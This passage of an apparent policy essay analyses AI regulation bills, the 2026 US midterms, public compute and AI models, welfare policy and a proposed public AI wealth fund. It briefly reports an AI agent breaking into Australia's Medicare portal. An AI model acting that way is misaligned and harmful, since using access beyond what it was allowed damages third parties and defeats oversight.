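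In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such rule. Legislators had already removed an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both states thus dropped stronger measures before most voters had heard of the bills.

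An earlier California bill, SB 1047, is harder to explain this way. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it attracted national news coverage in 2024. Newsom vetoed it anyway, after eight of California's members of Congress had intervened. But most of the argument was between researchers, investors and technology companies. Culpepper's theory depends on voters' attention, and heavy news coverage of an issue does not necessarily mean that it affects how many people choose to vote.

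California imposed much stricter rules on children's use of chatbots than on catastrophic risk, which is harder for most people to understand. This contrast supports Culpepper's argument, though legislators may also have found a time limit easier to write than a definition of a dangerous model.

### The midterm elections of November 2026

The midterms were a better test because AI had become a national political issue. Americans had favoured regulation for some time. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people can support a policy in a survey without thinking about it when they vote.

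In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and a public warning from a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, dozens of members of Congress announced proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. House Republicans and Democrats signed a joint letter asking for urgent legislation. A few days earlier, Trump had written on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

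The industry had prepared for the campaign much earlier. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. These early figures do not cover all of either side's spending, but they show that the industry was divided and that opponents of strict regulation began with far more money.

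Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide many contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The election is therefore good evidence that the industry's money could not buy it a friendlier Congress, but weak evidence that voters chose this Congress because of AI.

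When people voted directly on AI infrastructure, they mostly chose to restrict it. Landes cites figures showing that, of roughly 45 measures on data centres, about 33 were restrictive measures that passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure, so legislators who want to regulate dangerous models cannot assume that these voters agree with them.

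Culpepper's theory fits these events fairly well. Companies weakened the state bills while few people were paying attention and had much less success once AI was a campaign issue. But the theory is about who wins when politicians act, and Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. A president who wants to satisfy worried voters with little effort can also offer them something like the accord.

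### Four proposals for Congress

*Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) describes two coalitions that could write a federal AI law. One, made up of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, wants to restrain large technology companies and slow AI down. The other, made up of more centrist members of both parties, wants to speed up AI adoption and keep the United States ahead. The main proposals would give the government very different powers.

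| Proposal | Who would act | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, the federal testing centre | None |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A pause until reviews begin, and a permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Joint select committee | Members of both houses of Congress | Only by proposing a law |
| Kornbluh's procedures | An expert agency, with courts and states as a backup | Yes, if a developer cannot prove that a model meets the standards |

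#### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI proposes compulsory federal testing for the most capable models, but would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. According to Kornbluh, CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs. OpenAI wants CAISI to have more money, permanent legal status and better pay for its staff. If Congress didn't provide these, CAISI would miss more deadlines and developers would release more models without a completed test.

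The blueprint also calls for annual audits and regular measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI development. But its proposed reporting duty covers incidents involving "deployed models". The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running on an unreleased model. That breach happened 17 days after OpenAI published the blueprint, and OpenAI might not have had to report it under its own proposal.

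#### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Their bill would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working. A new cabinet department would then write safety rules and review models. Superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the most intelligent people, would stay illegal unless Congress changed the law. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders has separately proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies.

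The bill meets the second and third conditions for steering better than any rival, because the department would have clear authority and the penalties are severe. But it would be difficult to pass, since most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. Landes adds that the ban requires a definition of superintelligence that courts would uphold. The department would also have to keep lowering the compute threshold as training became more efficient.

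#### The joint select committee

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends that Congress create a temporary committee, with members from both houses, to address the danger of AI that automates AI research. Several committees normally share responsibility for such a subject. A single committee could hold hearings, demand documents and draft a bill that both houses might accept.

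Congress has used special groups on AI before, and they produced plans but no major law. The joint committee on the federal deficit in 2011 is another warning. Congress promised it a quick vote without amendments, but its 12 members, six from each party, could not agree on anything to vote on. A new committee would probably need a deadline and some unwelcome consequence for missing it. (The 2011 committee had both, in the form of automatic spending cuts, and still failed.)

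Members of Congress also need advice that doesn't come from the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology. Congress used to employ its own experts in the Office of Technology Assessment but closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. The office could not block a model, but it would make legislators less dependent on the industry for facts. Culpepper found that this dependence is one of the advantages business has.

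#### Kornbluh's faster procedures

Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, wants Congress to write specific duties into law. The older method of leaving agencies to interpret vague duties has become less reliable because the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges not to defer to agencies' reading of the law.

Kornbluh proposes that developers be required to prove that their models meet safety standards, as drug companies must for their drugs. Experts would write those standards by a fixed deadline, and if they missed it, a strict default rule would take effect automatically. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the law even if the president's officials did nothing.

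Congress used automatic defaults in 1984, when it banned the land disposal of many hazardous wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates. The threat of a complete ban gave the agency and the industry a reason to get the standards finished.

The most important difference between Kornbluh and OpenAI is whether a developer may release a model by default when its test is unfinished. Suppose a testing agency completes only 70% of its tests on time. Under OpenAI's rule, developers could release the other 30% of models anyway. If the rule instead barred release until testing was complete, developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded agency, whereas under OpenAI's rule they would lose nothing if the agency stayed small.

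Strict defaults can also do harm. A useful medical model might wait for months because the agency had too few staff, and a hostile administration could delay standards to keep a company's product off the market. Citizen lawsuits are open to similar abuse, since competitors could finance them. Courts could limit the delays by ordering the agency to finish, but models are often outdated before a court rules.

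### Thierer's case against political control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to putting politicians in charge of AI at all. Nobody knows in advance which products, methods and companies will succeed, he argues, so a country learns by letting many of them compete. If the government takes control, officials have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support. Thierer expects that to reduce innovation, protect favoured companies and endanger free speech, because AI is also a means of communication.

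Thierer objects mainly to government ownership and central planning, and he accepts taxes and regulations that apply generally. Most of his objection does not apply to the three state laws, because they do not prescribe what anyone builds. It applies much more to the Sanders and Casar bill, because the new department would decide which advanced models could exist.

One reply is that competition reveals what customers like but often not how a product affects everyone else. Services Australia was not OpenAI's customer when the agent broke into the Medicare portal, so it could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier. Australia's general laws did not protect it either.

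Thierer's warning about political favouritism is harder to dismiss. The Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic from far more than its own contracts, and a federal judge found that the administration had acted to punish the company for its criticism. But officials did this without a new AI regulator or a frontier AI law, so refusing to pass such a law would leave the president with much of the political control that Thierer fears. A law with published criteria would restrict officials as well as companies.

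## Public provision of income, computing power and AI services

Besides regulating companies, legislatures control budgets, so they can pay for things that companies would not supply, or would not supply to everyone. Public provision means goods, services or income that the state supplies as a right, regardless of the recipient's ability to pay. State schools and pensions are examples, and several governments now want to add computing power and AI models.

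The Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen argued in *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990) that public provision of income can decommodify labour. Most people have to sell their labour to live, which turns it into a commodity. Decommodification is the degree to which they can keep a socially acceptable standard of living without selling it. Esping-Andersen scored the pensions, sickness pay and unemployment benefits of 18 rich countries in 1980 by how easily people qualified, how long payments lasted and how much of a normal wage they replaced. Sweden scored highest, at 39.1, while the United States scored 13.8, ahead of only Australia.

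Governments may provide income, computing power or AI services to protect people from AI's effects, to give them access to it, or to change what developers build. A generous benefit helps a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot, but it doesn't change the chatbot. In a 2026 report, the American think tank Brookings similarly separated "buffers", such as a stronger safety net, from "brakes" on automation and "steers" that influence the choices of employers and workers.

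### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance in the United States replaces part of the wages of people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Employers pay for it through a tax that goes into state funds. Most states provide benefits for up to 26 weeks. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks, so a programmer who lost a well-paid job there might have received a total of $3,300. Claimants normally also have to look for work, so the insurance only briefly reduces their dependence on selling their labour.

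Unemployment insurance was a reasonable design for workers whose factory closed during a recession and reopened afterwards. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that nobody intended it for large, prolonged job losses or for retraining. A worker whose occupation is disappearing may need years to learn another one.

*A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, from the American workers' rights organisation NELP, accepts that AI has not yet caused widespread job loss but recommends repairing the unemployment insurance system before it does. In 2020 Congress instead added a patchwork of temporary programmes to the old system, and NELP warns against doing the same for AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours general benefits over special ones for workers displaced by AI, because nobody knows who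 those workers will be. Congress might design a scheme for young workers and then find that people in mid-career needed it more.

The early evidence shows a gap in this plan. The fall in employment in the American payroll data was among workers in their early twenties, and a graduate who never gets a first job has no wages to insure and usually cannot claim. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* proposes extending benefits to people entering the labour market, part-time workers and contractors.

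### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they need it or are looking for work. If it were large enough to live on, it would reduce people's dependence on paid work more than any insurance scheme would. In October 2025 Bonnie Watson Coleman, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed a three-year federal trial with 20,000 people, half of whom would receive a monthly payment equal to the rent of a two-bedroom home in their area. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, then Britain's investment minister, told the Financial Times that the country might need some kind of basic income to cushion industries that AI displaced.

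Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2025. A single person with no other income would still be below the official poverty line, which was about $1,300 a month that year. A government could recover part of the cost by taxing the payment back from people with high incomes. But much of the money would normally come from taxes on wages, and that revenue would shrink if AI took over a large share of the work.

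Trials of regular cash payments suggest that most recipients keep working. OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman helped to fund, arranged for 1,000 low-income Americans to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Their employment rate was two percentage points lower than that of 2,000 people who received $50 a month, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. In Germany, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years without reducing their working hours. These results are useful evidence on whether payments make people lazy, which was most critics' worry. They provide little evidence about a country where the jobs have gone, because everyone in the trials lived in an ordinary economy and knew the money would stop.

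### Whether payments strengthen citizens or make them dependent

Supporters of a strong safety net say it gives people power as well as money, because someone who can survive without a job can refuse a bad one. EPI's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* describes social insurance as helping workers leave employers who use AI to exploit them. PERI proposes paying benefits to people on strike and making benefits easier to claim for people who quit because AI had badly degraded their working conditions.

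A safety net that helps people strike gives them leverage only while someone needs their labour. In the simple model of concessions described earlier, a government would concede at most the chance of a strike multiplied by the output at risk. Suppose strike pay raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.4. The largest concession rises from 18 to 24 units when 60 units of output depend on labour, but only from 3 to 4 when 10 units do. A safety net therefore adds most to citizens' leverage before automation has gone far.

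Kulveit and colleagues raised the opposite worry, that people who live on state payments depend on the state. An episode from the pandemic supports both views. In mid-2021 about half of the American states ended extra federal unemployment benefits early, and many governors said employers could not find staff. The benefits had apparently let people refuse jobs, and politicians removed them for that reason.

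Pensions have been much harder to remove. When President Reagan proposed cutting early-retirement benefits in 1981, the Senate rejected it by 96 votes to 0. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people into the country's most active voters. They had a benefit to defend, and politicians learned to fear them. Depending on a payment made them more powerful, but they needed competitive elections to use that power.

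The way officials treat claimants also seems to matter. For a study published in 1999, Joe Soss interviewed Americans who received either disability insurance or a means-tested benefit for poor families. Caseworkers had a lot of discretion over the family benefit, and its recipients learned that complaining was pointless or risky. Many came to expect the same from government in general and were less likely to vote. Disability insurance followed clearer rules, and its recipients did not draw this lesson.

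A payment is more likely to strengthen citizens if everyone receives it under fixed rules and can enforce their right to it in court. But if the payment depended on taxes from three AI companies, voters would have a reason to oppose any rule that reduced those companies' profits, which is a version of the rentier-state problem.

### SyRI and the right to contest a decision

Enforceable rules are of little use to people who do not know how an official reached a decision. In 2014 the Dutch government gave itself the power to use SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Agencies could combine 17 categories of personal data, including income, debts, housing and education. A risk model searched the combined files for suspicious patterns and marked addresses for investigation. The agencies used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

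The government kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that fraudsters would otherwise learn to avoid detection. It did not automatically tell people that SyRI had marked them as a risk. Residents who did not know about their file could not correct errors in it or show that the pattern had an innocent explanation.

Such errors would be common even with a fairly accurate model. Suppose 2% of 100,000 households commit fraud, and the model flags 90% of them along with 5% of the honest households. It would flag 1,800 fraudulent households and 4,900 honest ones, so 73% of the flagged households would be honest.

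Civil rights groups, two writers and the trade union federation FNV sued the Dutch state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could properly check how the system worked. The government stopped using it and did not appeal. The ruling restored some of the power that benefit claimants had lost, but it took an organised coalition to win it and came more than five years after the law was passed. In 2024 parliament approved another law on sharing data to fight crime and fraud, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

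SyRI was much simpler than a frontier model. A modern model could give every refused claimant a fluent explanation, but the explanation might not describe what determined the result. Claimants can use AI to write better appeals, but only if they know there is a decision to appeal.

The Dutch court also had a statute to strike down. Darius and colleagues constructed a scenario in which a kind of social scoring emerges from interactions among several AI agents in a welfare system. In that case, a judge might have no single rule to annul. A welfare agency that uses AI would therefore need to tell people about each automated decision, give them the real reasons and let them appeal to an official with authority to change the result.

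### How a public option affects private suppliers

When people need a service and not just money, the state can offer that service, free or for a fee, alongside private companies. This is called a public option, and it can put pressure on those companies in three ways.

A public supplier can serve as a benchmark. If it provides a service for $10, customers and regulators can ask why a company charges $20. It also guarantees customers an alternative, which limits what a company can charge. A customer who thinks the private version is worth $4 more than the $10 public one will pay at most $14 for it. Finally, a government that buys for millions of people can bargain for better terms.

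Experience in other industries is mixed. Researchers at Harvard compared 27 American communities in 2018 and found that in 23 of them, the publicly owned fibre network charged less for basic broadband, averaged over four years, than its private competitors. This supports the benchmark argument, though it does not show that the private companies lowered their prices in response.

Chile provides a more direct test, because many municipalities opened public pharmacies in the second half of the 2010s. Atal, Cuesta and colleagues report in *The Economics of the Public Option* (2024) that these pharmacies sold the same drugs for about a third of the private price but were less convenient. Private pharmacies lost their most price-sensitive customers and raised their prices slightly, because those who stayed were willing to pay more. This left people who switched better off and those who stayed worse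 off. A cheap but inferior public chatbot could also raise the price of commercial ones.

The evidence for purchasing power is stronger. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs paid on average 54% less per unit for a sample of drugs than Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The department can leave an overpriced drug off its list if there is a substitute, whereas Medicare could not negotiate prices then.

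In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply US federal agencies with their products for $1 for a year. The low price may owe less to the government's bargaining skill than to the companies' hope that officials would come to depend on their products. A purchaser keeps its bargaining power only if it can still stop using the products when the discount ends.

### Apertus, Switzerland's public model

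Switzerland has gone further than most countries by building its own model, Apertus, through the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can check how they made the model.

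Training the model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 6 million hours of processor time, using up to 4,096 chips at once. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, the processor time would have cost about $15 million. The Swiss AI Initiative, which developed the model, began with more than 10 million hours of processor time, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* also reports a grant of 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028. The whole Alps supercomputer has 10,752 of these chips, whereas OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million similar chips at the end of 2025.

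Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that Apertus has had four million downloads and has at least 70 known deployments. The number of deployments is more informative, because one person can download a model many times. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Anyone can also try it on Public AI's website, which offers one version without a login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

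Apertus is far behind the frontier. A specialist at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works with the model, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared in September 2025. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, can interpret images and follows instructions better, but still trails other open-weight models at tasks with several steps.

Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, compared Apertus 1.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. On 20 identical questions, Apertus averaged 4.70 points out of 6 and Luna 5.15. In ordinary use, 59% of Apertus's answers were substantively good, against 87% of Luna's. Some of the difference came from the search software around each model, and the test was small. But Apertus also cost about four times as much per token, so Swiss officials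 cannot use it to challenge OpenAI on price.

Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" (CSCS, 2026). Hernández-Cano and colleagues left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training by January 2025, even where an older copy was available. This gives regulators a benchmark, because a company can no longer tell them that nobody can train a useful large model without such pages. The company can still say that a model trained this way will perform worse, and a member of the Singaporean team that adapted Apertus agrees that doing without some data has drawbacks.

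Apertus gives people access to AI and shows that developers could build it differently, but there is no sign that OpenAI or Google has changed a model in response. A public model that is two years behind the most capable systems cannot replace them or make them safer, which matters if those systems pose the greatest danger.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The United States has concentrated on giving researchers access to computing power. In January 2023 an official task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, and by autumn 2025 it had given more than 400 research teams access to computers, data or models. Congress had not provided the $2.6 billion by the end of 2025.

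Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million worth of technology and support, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits, so public researchers who want to study these companies' products depend partly on their donations. The pilot does not train frontier models, but it can help with the first condition for steering. Academics need substantial computing power to test large models, and a government with no independent experts has to rely on what developers tell it.

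### Europe's planned gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for a much larger project of up to seven "gigafactories", which are data centres for training and running advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, they would cost about €30 billion in total, with a third from public funds, and each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips. Together they would more than double the EU's AI computing capacity.

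The EU's own contribution depends on the size of the project, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

| | Medium-sized | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each in phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for each in phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

These amounts add up to €5 billion, which member states must at least match. But only the €1 billion for phase one is certain. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget, which politicians have not yet agreed on.

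The programme is also late. After 77 groups expressed interest, the Commission hoped to choose the sites by the end of 2025. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that national governments then asked for more time to arrange their share of the money. It gives new bid deadlines of 3 December 2026 for large projects and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. EuroHPC (2026), the EU body running the tender, expects the sites to open within 18 months of selection in early 2027, so probably in the second half of 2028.

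Early interest in the sites is giving way to scepticism about the business model, according to three participants in the bidding cited in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Industry experts in the same article said the main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent computers to train their own models. The rules call for an even split between training and running models, but current demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for running them. Deutsche Telekom is still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

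Private developers spend far more. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026. At $1.17 to the euro, the EU's €30 billion is about $35 billion, or about one twenty-fifth of Anthropic's total. The sums cover different periods and different things, since Anthropic will use much of its money to rent hardware that other companies own. Even if the EU spent its money over eight years and Anthropic over 15, Anthropic would spend almost 14 times as much each year.

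The gap in what Europe could build is smaller than the gap in money. At the chip speed assumed earlier for H100s, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Developers need far more computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and Europe would also need the researchers. Still, one completed site, unlike Alps, would be large enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model.

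Whether such a model would serve European voters depends on who gets to use the chips. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that public authorities will commit in advance to buying computing time rather than own the sites. The EU's purchase is limited to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If member states only match that amount, public bodies will pay for about a third of the equipment, and private customers will have to buy most of the remaining computing time. Those customers may include the large American cloud companies that the project is supposed to make Europe less dependent on, and these companies' services can be exempt from the project's sovereignty conditions. The chips will also be American, so a US government could withhold later deliveries.

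Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, warns that public computing takes the power to exclude people away from investors and gives it to whoever writes the rules for sharing the computers. Lovén also thinks that public computing and open weights depend on each other. Open weights are little use to people who cannot afford to run them, and a public data centre that runs only closed models leaves the models' developers in charge.

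The EU could use those sharing rules to steer AI development by reserving its computing time for developers who accept independent testing, report incidents and respect authors' wishes about their data, as Apertus's developers do. A European start-up that could not otherwise afford to train a large model would have good reason to agree, but Anthropic and OpenAI would not, because they can get computing power elsewhere.

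## Public ownership of AI companies

A government that owned half of Anthropic or OpenAI could vote on what the company does, so it would not need to bargain with the company over computing time.

A share in a company normally gives its owner a claim on the profits and a vote on decisions, including who sits on the board of directors that appoints the chief executive. Companies can separate these rights. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls more than half of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A government could likewise be entitled to a large part of an AI company's profits and have no say in what it builds.

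A government that owns shares in an AI company can steer it only through the votes attached to those shares. If a public fund receives $1 billion a year from a developer, citizens become slightly richer, but the developer can still release the same models on the same schedule.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares to a government-owned investment fund, until the fund owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so each existing share would represent half as much of the company as before.

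Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued more shares, even to its own employees, would have to give the fund an equal number. The fund would also receive half of every class of share, so Zuckerberg could not keep control of Meta's AI business through shares with extra votes.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. That includes revenue from data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10^25 operations, so Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI would all have to pay. The Treasury would adjust the compute threshold every year as training becomes more efficient.

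Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Afterwards the AI company could not belong to a company in another industry, share directors with it or lend it money. Google would have to split in two, and someone would have to decide which half got its search engine, which uses Gemini to answer questions. Ninety days is very short compared with the almost two years AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies after agreeing to do so in January 1982. The separation would also cut Google DeepMind off from Google's advertising profits, so it could slow frontier AI even if the fund never cast a vote.

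### Who would cast the votes

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose its seven members, four from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Five of the seats would be for people who represent or know about labour, investment funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

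The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as the commission's shares allowed. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. Other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), an article in The Nation, defends the plan mainly because of these votes. Voters cannot elect OpenAI's board or decide whether a model should put accuracy ahead of engagement, but public directors could press for such changes from inside the company. They could also act faster than a regulator. Within months of gaining partial control of US Steel, the Trump administration made the company reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois.

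Directors would also learn things that regulators do not. A public director at OpenAI could have asked about the Medicare portal breach in August 2026, weeks before Australia heard of it. But directors normally have to keep company information confidential, so that director might not have been allowed to warn Australia.

With half of the votes, the fund could block a merger by itself but would need at least one other shareholder's support to force a change, because most shareholder resolutions need more than half to pass. Boards also leave most decisions to managers. If ten directors split five to five on a proposal to delay a new model, the proposal fails and the managers release the model as planned. The fund could veto releases only if the company's rules required the board to approve them.

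Another clause forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. This is a sensible precaution against a cartel, but it might also stop the commission from getting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay a dangerous kind of model together.

### The promised $1,000

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people.

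The arithmetic is right, but the 5% refers to the market value of the shares, not the cash the companies pay out. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends. Wilkins and Tucker expect the fund's dividend income to be only tens of billions of dollars a year. If it were $50 billion, each person would get about $147.

The bill says that payments must not require the fund to sell shares. The commission might still choose to sell some, but the fund would then lose votes and future profits. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, a 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the tax that Sanders adopted, think the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence (*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*). That is plausible for small sales, but not for sales large enough to pay everyone $1,000 a year.

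Nobody would have a legal right to the money, either. Congress would decide each year whether to spend it on direct payments, health care, education or housing.

The amount available would also change with the stock market:

| Value of the fund | 5% of that value | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $368 |

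The lowest value is not necessarily the result of a crash. Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* gives $2.5 trillion as the value of half of the seven largest AI companies, so the estimate depends heavily on which companies one counts. But share prices can also fall quickly. Technology and AI shares lost trillions of dollars in value on 5 November 2026, after the Democrats won Congress, according to Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?*

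Sanders's office says that the companies would bear such losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose an investment, and the bill prohibits using the fund to rescue a failing company. But the fund would bear half of any fall in value. The bill averages the fund's value over just one year, so a lasting fall would soon reduce what Congress could pay out to people who had come to rely on the money.

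Payments from public ownership might be largest when people need them most, because AI companies will probably be extremely valuable if AI replaces many workers. If AI disappoints investors instead, most people will probably keep their jobs, unless the resulting crash causes a recession. Public ownership could therefore be useful insurance against automation even if it is an unreliable source of income.

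In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, Nolan objects from the left that the federal government does not need a fund to pay people. It issues its own currency, so Congress can send everyone a cheque at any time, provided the spending does not cause too much inflation. If Nolan is right, the shareholder votes the fund would hold are a better reason to create it than the money it would pay out.

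### Norway's and Alaska's funds

Sanders presents Norway and Alaska as examples to follow. Norway's fund owns more than 2% of all European shares, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* It generally cannot hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company, and it invests only outside Norway. The Norwegian state therefore cannot run the companies it invests in through the fund, and it does not regulate most of what they do.

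Norway's fund can still try persuasion. Wilkins and Tucker report that it has used its votes to limit executive pay and to support employee representation on boards. The Norwegian government has also told it to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. But other shareholders make the final decision. The American fund would own stakes five times Norway's limit, in companies that its own government regulates. Norway's experience is therefore weak evidence about how the American fund would behave.

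Norway is also more cautious with the money, limiting annual spending to 3% of the fund, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). At that rate, a $7 trillion fund would provide $618 per person a year.

Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund it built with oil revenue. Each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Reason attributes the changes to the state taking money for its own budget. Alaskan law has a dividend formula, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that residents receive only what the legislature approves each year. Congress would have the same freedom under the Sanders bill. Alaska's fund is a model for sharing profits, but it gives residents no direct say in the companies it owns.

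### Stakes negotiated by the White House

The Trump administration has been acquiring shares without waiting for a new law. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count of 41 stakes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But only 15 of these deals had closed and four had partly closed as of November 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*.

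Two of the deals separate profits from control in opposite ways. The government holds about 10% of the chip maker Intel, but it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In US Steel it has a "golden share", which lets it veto some decisions but gives it no claim on profits.

| Arrangement | Public share of profits | Public say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Half | Half of the votes, and board seats |
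| Norway's fund | Usually 10% at most | Usually 10% of the votes at most |
| Intel | About 10% | Almost none |
| US Steel | None | A veto over some decisions |
| Full nationalisation | All | All |

In June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate its shares, while Anthropic was not taking part. A month later, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about a 5% stake. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, that stake is worth $50 billion, or a one-time sum of about $147 per American. According to CBS News, Trump has also reportedly considered a stake in Nvidia, although he said in November that he had concerns about legal problems such as insider trading.

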